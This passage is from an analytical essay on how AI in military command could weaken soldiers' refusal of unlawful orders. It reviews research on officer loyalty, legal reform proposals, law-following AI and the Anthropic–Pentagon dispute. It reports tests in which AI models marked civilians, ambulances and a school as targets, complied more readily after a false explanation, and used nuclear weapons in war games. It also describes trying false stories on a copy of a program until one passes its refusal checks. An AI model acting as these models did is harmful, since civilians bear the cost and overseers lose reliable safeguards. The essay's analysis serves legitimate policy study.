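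Nepstad's three cases cannot establish general rules, and she used them to generate hypotheses for others to test. It is also easy to say afterwards that troops thought Mubarak weak and the king of Bahrain strong. The protesters' methods probably mattered too. *Disaggregating Defection* finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to cause large shifts in soldiers' loyalty, but only shifts of certain kinds.

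### Generals and field officers

Loyalties can also differ by rank. In *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, Albrecht and Ohl (2016) use fieldwork on Bahrain, Yemen and Syria to argue that explanations of how armies respond to unrest often fail because they ignore hierarchy. Officers and soldiers have different interests and face different constraints. Both may stay loyal, resist by joining the ruler's opponents, or exit, for instance by remaining in barracks or going abroad. In Egypt the generals decided for the whole army, so individual soldiers never had to choose between shooting and refusing.

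Senior officers may also avoid giving an order that would divide their troops. Dworschak cites research by Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, who found that military leaders prefer not to order deployments that could cause some units to break away. Divided loyalties in the lower ranks can therefore restrain a general who has no objection to the order himself.

In South Korea, the division between ranks was unusually visible. *Who do the soldiers stand for?* (Wang, 2025) contrasts generals who tried to carry out most of President Yoon's orders and later gave vague testimony with field officers who delayed the orders and later spoke plainly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki of the special forces testified at Yoon's trial that he was loyal to "the organization and the country" and not to a person, repeating a remark that had made Yoon famous as a prosecutor 12 years earlier.

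Wang suggests several reasons for the difference. The generals were in their mid-50s and the field officers about ten years younger, so the two groups may have learned different assumptions about democracy. He says the generals had all graduated from the military academy and the field officers had not. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, had promoted later graduates of the academy to three-star rank and then gave them the main tasks of martial law. Wang concludes that they were loyal to Kim because he had advanced their careers.

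The minister's promotions are the most convincing of these explanations, but Wang's column is weak evidence about rank in general because Wang picked field officers already known for resisting. The colonel who commanded the 707th Special Mission Group was also a field officer, and he flew to parliament with his men. The generals' vagueness in court may have reflected the charges they faced more than their loyalties, though one of them, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon had ordered soldiers to drag out the lawmakers.

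Field officers were also in a different position on the night, because they received the order second-hand and several had to send their own soldiers to face citizens. Lower rank does not in itself make people more lawful. In 1967, for example, junior Chinese officials deposed their superiors with Mao's encouragement.

Even if Wang is wrong about the academy, the case shows the limits of selection. A minister who spends many months choosing a few generals still cannot easily choose every colonel, lawyer, pilot and airspace controller they will need. Here, several people the minister had not chosen slowed the operation down.

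### What AI-mediated command could add

The studies of rival forces, ethnic armies and the Arab uprisings concern human armies, and none tests AI, so they support only inferences about how software might change selection.

If software had done the South Korean colonels' work, the generals picked by the minister would have had fewer subordinates he had not picked. Replacing people with software would also weaken the restraint that Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe, because a general who commanded machines would worry less about splitting his troops.

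Software could also help rulers select loyal officers more precisely. Rulers have used ethnicity to judge loyalty because they cannot see what their officers think. A military network's records of which targets an operator questions and whom she writes to could be a better guide. Suppose one officer in twenty would knowingly carry out the strike on the party office. The president's staff choose from officers who pass a screening program, which misjudges a certain share of both the willing and the unwilling.

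| Share of officers the program misjudges | Chance that someone who passes is willing | Chance that all 5 chosen are willing | Chance that all 60 chosen are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 1% | 84% | 42% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% | 32% |

Most officers who pass the least accurate program's screening are unwilling, because there were so many more unwilling officers to begin with. Better screening helps the president much more when he needs only five people. The table assumes that the program's mistakes are independent and that unwilling officers always refuse. The mistakes might not be independent, and many unwilling officers would sometimes obey.

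There is no evidence that any program could judge officers this accurately. To predict who would obey an unlawful order, it would need many examples of people who had received one, and those are rare. A program trained on promotions or superiors' ratings would mostly identify officers who please their superiors. Officers who knew about the screening would also have a strong reason to feign enthusiasm. The president might end up with a staff that includes officers who had only pretended to be willing and would refuse an unlawful order.

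In McLauchlin's account, the favoured officers in an ethnic army stay because they share the ruler's fate. Software that screened officers one by one, even accurately, would not give them that reason to stay. The officers it chose might belong to any group, and the opposition could offer each of them a pardon. If they served for pay and promotion, they would still leave once they expected the president to fall. Individual selection might cause less resentment, however, because an officer who never received certain tasks might not know she had been excluded.

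Software can also decide who receives each order. Assad could send one division and hold back another, but a network could assign the party office as a target to the targeteer least likely to question it. The president's staff would not have to dismiss or transfer anyone, and the other targeteers would continue with ordinary work.

A force that uses AI relies on people whom no general has selected. An engineer at a defence contractor may feel loyal to her employer, her profession or another country. When Poland runs Maven, its officers will depend on software from an American company whose staff owe no loyalty to the Polish president. Such people might refuse to support an unlawful order that Polish officers would carry out, or they might help with one because they have no ties to its victims. Bahrain's rulers recruited Sunni foreigners into their security forces partly because those recruits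 had few ties to the Shia majority. Whether contractors protect the law therefore depends on their loyalties, as it does for soldiers.

An AI system with singular loyalty, which obeys one person above the law, would make much of this selection unnecessary. The leader would need only the few people who could change the system or switch it off.

### What selection costs the leader

Choosing officers for loyalty usually means passing over better ones. According to Dworschak's review, governments that fear coups often promote people for their ethnic, religious or family ties, discourage joint exercises and keep moving senior officers between posts. These measures make it harder for officers to plot, but also to fight. The World's *Civil workshopping part II* (2022) quotes McLauchlin's conclusion that personalist rulers, who concentrate power in themselves, tend to have ineffective armed forces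 and are "especially prone" to rebellions by parts of their own armies.

This is good evidence that selection has often weakened rulers, but it does not show that selection fails. Assad held power for more than thirteen years after the uprising began, with substantial help from Iran and Russia. Bombing an undefended party office also takes less skill than winning a war, so a leader might accept forces too incompetent to defeat a foreign army.

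AI could further reduce the effectiveness lost when a president chooses staff officers for loyalty over ability. If software does most of the staff work, a loyal but mediocre staff may perform almost as well as a good one. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the software works. A mediocre staff would be less able to notice software failures, and officers whose careers depended on pleasing the president would hesitate to tell him about them.

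Automation would have a harder time removing officers' resentment. An officer who loses influence to a select group with better software has the same grievance as one who loses it to a presidential guard, and coup attempts have tended to increase when rulers created new forces like such guards. If a president began building an automated army, the regular army might move against him before the new one was ready.

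## Ways to preserve refusal, and the case against relying on it

A leader with a few handpicked officers and capable software has little to fear from refusal by the rest of the force. Reformers have suggested making refusal legally safer, requiring people in posts that software could fill, and building software that refuses unlawful orders. These proposals make sense only if refusal does more good than harm, which many officers and politicians dispute.

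### Clearer law and independent advice

American law places most of the risk of a doubtful order on the person who refuses it. Maurer has drafted changes for Congress that would move some of that risk to the person who gives the order. Under his draft, an order is unlawful if any of these is true:

- It directs someone to commit a crime or to violate a federal law, a state law or a treaty.
- It conflicts with the legal rights of the person who receives it.
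- It exceeds the authority of the person who gives it.
- It is contrary to the Constitution.
- It is not "clear, specific, and narrowly drawn" to accomplish a valid military purpose.

Maurer would also make it a crime to issue an order knowing that it is unlawful, or with reckless disregard for whether it is. Knowingly passing on an unlawful order would be a crime too, even if it came from the president or the defense secretary. Failing to disobey an unlawful order would count as dereliction of duty.

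The last condition might cover a standing instruction to attack whatever appears in a queue, since nobody has specified a target. The ban on forwarding orders would be less effective when software forwards them, because it applies only to people who know the order is unlawful. If a program forwards the order for the strike on the party office, there may be nobody between the president's staff and the crew who knows it is unlawful.

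Maurer's package could also put the people it is meant to help at legal risk whether they obey or refuse. He keeps the presumption that orders are lawful, because soldiers sometimes have to obey at once and in danger. The pilot who thinks her order is 70 per cent likely to be unlawful would still risk conviction if she refused and a judge found the order lawful. Under the package, she could also be charged for obeying, although the defence of superior orders would often protect her. Maurer says she should ask a superior or a military lawyer, which works if she has time and they are honest.

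Nohle would instead give soldiers a right to refuse any order that they "honestly and reasonably believe" exceeds the legal powers of whoever gave it. The grounds would include the international ban on aggression and the constitutional rules on who may decide to go to war. An honest and reasonable belief would protect the pilot even if it turned out to be wrong. Michael New and Ehren Watada, whose courts would not examine whether their missions were legal, could have argued their cases on the merits.

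Nohle disputes the usual reply that soldiers must obey so that elected civilians control the army. She argues that soldiers owe their obedience to superior officers, not to the civilian government. If a president exceeds the legal limits on his power to use force, obedience helps him escape democratic control. She also cites research that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and that people tend to obey even without a legal duty.

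That research makes her proposal look safer but also less useful, because a right that few people exercise will stop few orders. The right would matter most if one of those few held a post needed to carry out the order. A harder problem is that experts often disagree about whether a war is legal. Two pilots in one squadron could reasonably reach opposite conclusions, and their commander would not know who would fly until the morning of the mission.

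Germany already lets soldiers refuse more orders than the United States does. Orders to German soldiers must be compatible with human dignity and useful for service, according to Grimal and Pollard in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021). In 2003 a German major, Florian Pfaff, refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him to captain, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of freedom of conscience. The German army has continued to function since then, though it has not had to fight a large war.

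Independent legal advice could help soldiers use whatever rights they have. A commander's lawyer works for the commander, and Hegseth removed two of the top military lawyers in 2025. The Orders Project connects troops with lawyers outside the chain of command. This is most useful for orders that soldiers hear about days in advance, such as a deployment to an American city. A targeteer cannot show a secret folder to a civilian lawyer, and has no time to call one about each target when handling 21 an hour. Lawyers with security clearances who did not answer to the commander could review the folder, but there would still be too little time to consult them about each target.

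### Required human posts

The law can protect someone who refuses an order only if a person still receives it. One way to ensure this is to require independent approval from several people. American land-based nuclear missiles work roughly like this. Two officers in an underground launch centre must act together, and normally a second centre must also send the launch command.

This arrangement makes it very hard for a rogue officer to start a nuclear war. It was not built to stop a president, because the crews check that an order is authentic but do not judge whether it is lawful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Requiring a person to carry out an order therefore does little to preserve refusal if that person may not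 question it.

A second approver adds little if the general who wants to bomb the party office chooses both approvers. The second approver should be someone whose career the general does not control and who can see the evidence behind the target.

Another approach is to limit how much force one person may direct. Suppose again that a leader needs 200 of an army's 1,000 armed drones and that each operator has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to obey him. The table shows how likely he is to find enough willing operators if he cannot choose them.

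| Most drones one operator may direct | Willing operators he needs | Chance that he finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 4 of 20 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 of 50 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 20 of 100 | 0.2% |

A limit of ten drones per operator would make the leader's task very difficult, even if the operators were no more principled than before. But the limit works only if the leader cannot raise it, give one person several accounts or select the operators. It could also cause the military to lose battles, since an enemy without one could send more drones with fewer people.

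A blanket requirement for human control would also ban weapons that many armies already use. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft identification experiment, says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. One American gun shoots down mortar rounds, which leaves no time for two approvals. Lawmakers could exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells and apply the strictest rules to force used against people inside the country. This exemption would weaken protection very little, because a gun that only shoots down shells is of little use in a coup.

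### American policy on human judgement

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new types of autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from this review.

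The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and it does not define "appropriate", which is why commentators still disagreed in 2026 about how much human involvement it requires. It is also the department's own policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). This limited what outside companies could forbid. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

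The memorandum regulates contracts, so it does not repeal the directive, which regulates weapons. But a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up the chance to set its own limits. If the department weakened the directive, a use the directive had prohibited could go ahead under the same contract. The department's own lawyers would also normally be the first to decide whether a use was lawful.

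Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, a binding rule against them would barely restrict its plans. But a spokesman's statement does not bind the current secretary or a later one.

Congress has addressed nuclear weapons more directly. The defence act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. This keeps people in the launch process but does not specify whether they may refuse. For conventional weapons, the political mood is against new limits. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, by Hiebert, quotes Hegseth's slogan "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

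### Software that refuses

If software replaces people in the chain of command, perhaps it should be able to refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard imagine a future AI that checks every human order before carrying it out. It would continually verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. It would also look for signs that the commander was acting from revenge or self-preservation. They divide these tasks among several independent systems, each assigned one question, and test the idea on the extreme case of a machine that rejects a nuclear launch.

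Grimal and Pollard compare an AI that can refuse orders to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's dangerous mistake. Because the law of war requires commanders to take all feasible precautions, they argue that future commanders will have to use such AI and respect its refusals. But the AI could also malfunction, as they note an anti-stall system did before Boeing's 737 Max fleet was grounded in 2019. Faulty sensor readings had caused that system to push down the noses of two airliners, which crashed, killing 346 people. Grimal and Pollard would also let the AI reject a lawful order if it detected human error, which gives it far more authority than any soldier has.

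*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should have a duty closer to that of a human subordinate. They should refuse to break a core set of laws even when their users instruct them to. The law could impose duties on these agents without giving them rights. The proposal is strictest about governments, because an official with thousands of AI "henchmen" would no longer depend on employees who might refuse.

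Anthropic included a similar idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave. The constitution observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, and asks Claude to regard itself as one of those hands. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and elections, and acts openly. But it covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

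Software might recognise some unlawful orders better than people do. In the divided version of the party-office strike, four people each knew one suspicious fact, and a program with access to all four files could connect those facts. It would also not be subject to the pressures that can keep people from refusing, such as the risk of losing a pension or angering a general.

But the president's staff could secretly try one false story after another on a copy of the program, which they could not do with Colonel Kim. If each story had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the program's checks, at least one of twenty would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. That story would then probably work on every copy in the force.

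It also matters who controls the refusal. A president who can switch it off is not restrained by it, but if nobody can, the army has weapons that its lawful commanders do not fully control, and a fault could disarm it in a war. Anthropic tries to avoid the second danger in Claude's constitution, which lets Claude decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but not sabotage a task or resist retraining. The restraint then lasts only as long as the people who can retrain the model want it to. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a court or an independent inspector to approve any change to a military system's refusal rules, though there would be pressure to set that requirement aside in an urgent war.

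### Evidence on whether AI refuses

Current AI systems do not refuse reliably. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as misreporting the roll of a die, and let them delegate the tasks to a human or AI agent. AI agents were far more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat fully. Specific prohibitions reduced the AI agents' cheating but usually did not end it.

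The experiment had small stakes and used models that are now old, but unlike most of the other evidence, it compares humans and machines given similar instructions. It suggests that replacing people with AI could remove some refusals even if nobody designed the AI to be disloyal.

Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested newer models in a study dated 17 November 2026. They made nearly 200 images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, as drones might see it, and asked models from eight companies to mark military targets. They also gave some models an innocent but false reason for the request. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* report these shares of responses in which the model marked at least one target.

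| Model | Plain request | With the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |

Marking an enemy tank is not unlawful, so these figures mostly measure willingness to help with targeting. Other results bear more directly on unlawful orders. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. In satellite images of Minab, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, and OpenAI's three models never did. The false explanation hardly changed the result for Opus 5.5 (23 of 32). This looks more like a failure to recognise a civilian building than a willingness to attack one.

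In another test, the researchers showed models the simulated results of strikes that had followed their answers. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a run in which Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults, either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. After all six had been killed in the simulation, the model declined to continue and wrote that its answers seemed to be "the confirmation step before strikes on people".

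According to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*, the models usually rejected direct requests to decide on a strike but were much more willing to do the analyst's part of the work. Similarly, Milgram's participants obeyed most when somebody else gave the shock. A safeguard that covers only the final decision would therefore miss most of the posts in the strike on the party office. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, calls AI companies' red lines "a remarkably low bar" because of this same gap. In her view, a focus on fully autonomous weapons diverts attention from the tools that already help people choose targets.

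Refusal can also change between versions of a model. When the researchers used satellite images, the share of responses with a marked target rose from 6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, to 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers link the rise in Anthropic's models to the constitution of January 2026, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. This may be right, but the models differ in many other ways, including how well they read images. An army that relied on software to refuse would have to retest it after every update.

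Anthropic said that the uses in the study broke its rules and that it was adding safeguards, and OpenAI gave a similar reply. Vals tested commercial models, so military versions could behave differently. It also did not test whether a model would carry out an order it assessed as part of a coup.

Other studies offer little reassurance. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial language models on 519 prompts based on military doctrine and found "critical gaps". In war games run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The models were playing national leaders, not receiving orders, but the result casts doubt on the idea that AI would reject an unwise launch.

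### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse before any order exists, by limiting how the military may use its product. Anthropic had supplied Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

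At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon formally applied the label in March.

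Anthropic's case rested mainly on reliability. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that present models could not power them safely. The company also argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. In an interview that month, Amodei raised a separate concern, that drones would not disobey illegal orders. Making the weapons more reliable would not address that concern.

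The government's case was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. For example, a commander could discover during a battle that the software's terms of service forbid the next step.

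Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and that it had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a danger. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

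The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. By Lin's account of the undisputed facts, the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model, so it could not have blocked an unlawful order when it was given. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found the company had enough control because it trains the model and could in theory send updates. The appeals court also cited tasks that the model had refused. In one known case, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this.

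That reasoning could discourage companies from building AI that refuses unlawful orders. If a model's refusals count as evidence that its maker is a security risk, a company that wants military contracts has a reason to remove them. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

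Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. The designation stands until the full court acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two restrictions in the court record, though the rules Anthropic announced for Claude in October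 do bar building software for targeting or fire control.

The dispute supports Hegseth's point about other vendors. xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, so when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost a good model but kept its access to AI. The refusal still gave the public and Congress a chance to debate these uses before anyone gave an unlawful order. A soldier's refusal during an operation rarely gives them that chance.

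### The case against military disobedience

A person who refuses an order may be wrong. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful and that a reviewer blocks half of the unlawful orders but also 2 per cent of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, she would block 5 unlawful ones and about 200 lawful ones. Some of those 200 might have protected soldiers under fire or stopped an attack on civilians. Software with the same error rates would make the same mistakes faster and at every base.

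Refusal can also be partisan. In March 1914, while the British government was preparing to give Ireland home rule, more than 50 cavalry officers at the Curragh camp near Dublin said they would rather be dismissed than march against opponents of home rule in Ulster. The war secretary assured them in writing that the army would not be used to crush that opposition. The cabinet disowned the assurance and he resigned, but the officers had shown an elected government that it might not be able to enforce its law. Soldiers who opposed racial integration could have reasoned the same way in 1957, when President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort black students into a school in Little Rock.

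Refusal can even help a coup. In March 1920 rebel troops marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected German government asked its generals to resist, but most of them declined to send soldiers against other soldiers, so ministers had to flee the capital and the republic nearly fell.

On this view, a democracy is safer if soldiers obey and courts, legislatures and voters deal with bad leaders, because officers who dislike an election result could also use any right to refuse. A supplier's veto looks even worse, since nobody elects a company's executives, its shareholders may live abroad, and one change to a widely used model could affect a whole army at once. If Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons because of its values, a company with investments to protect could forbid the defence of an ally.

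Much of this is right, and it counts heavily against a general right to disobey orders one thinks unwise, but less against refusing unlawful orders. The Curragh officers and the generals of 1920 could not claim that the law forbade what their governments wanted, so a rule protecting only refusals of unlawful orders would not have covered them. Partisan officers would certainly still try to describe their objections as legal ones.

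Mistaken refusals also do less harm if someone can review them quickly. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates, deciding independently, has to confirm each block. Of the 200 lawful orders that the first reviewer stopped, only about 4 would stay blocked, but only two or three of the 5 unlawful ones would stay blocked as well. Requiring confirmation makes sense for urgent combat orders, where delay can kill. When the order is to shoot demonstrators or bomb a party's office, a day's delay rarely does much harm, so one objection could be enough to pause it until a court had ruled.

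Obeying elected leaders is no safeguard if those leaders break the law. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law in time partly because some officers had been slow to obey an elected president. Refusal also ended the Kapp putsch. Kapp gave up after four days because civil servants would not carry out his instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike.

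The objection to suppliers is harder to answer. A company that openly declines a contract takes no power from the government, which can buy elsewhere, as Judge Lin observed. This no longer holds if the government has no other supplier, or if the company can alter a system that soldiers already depend on. A legislature could take the decision away from companies by setting the limits in law, but it would have to do so before a president who opposed those limits controlled the machines.
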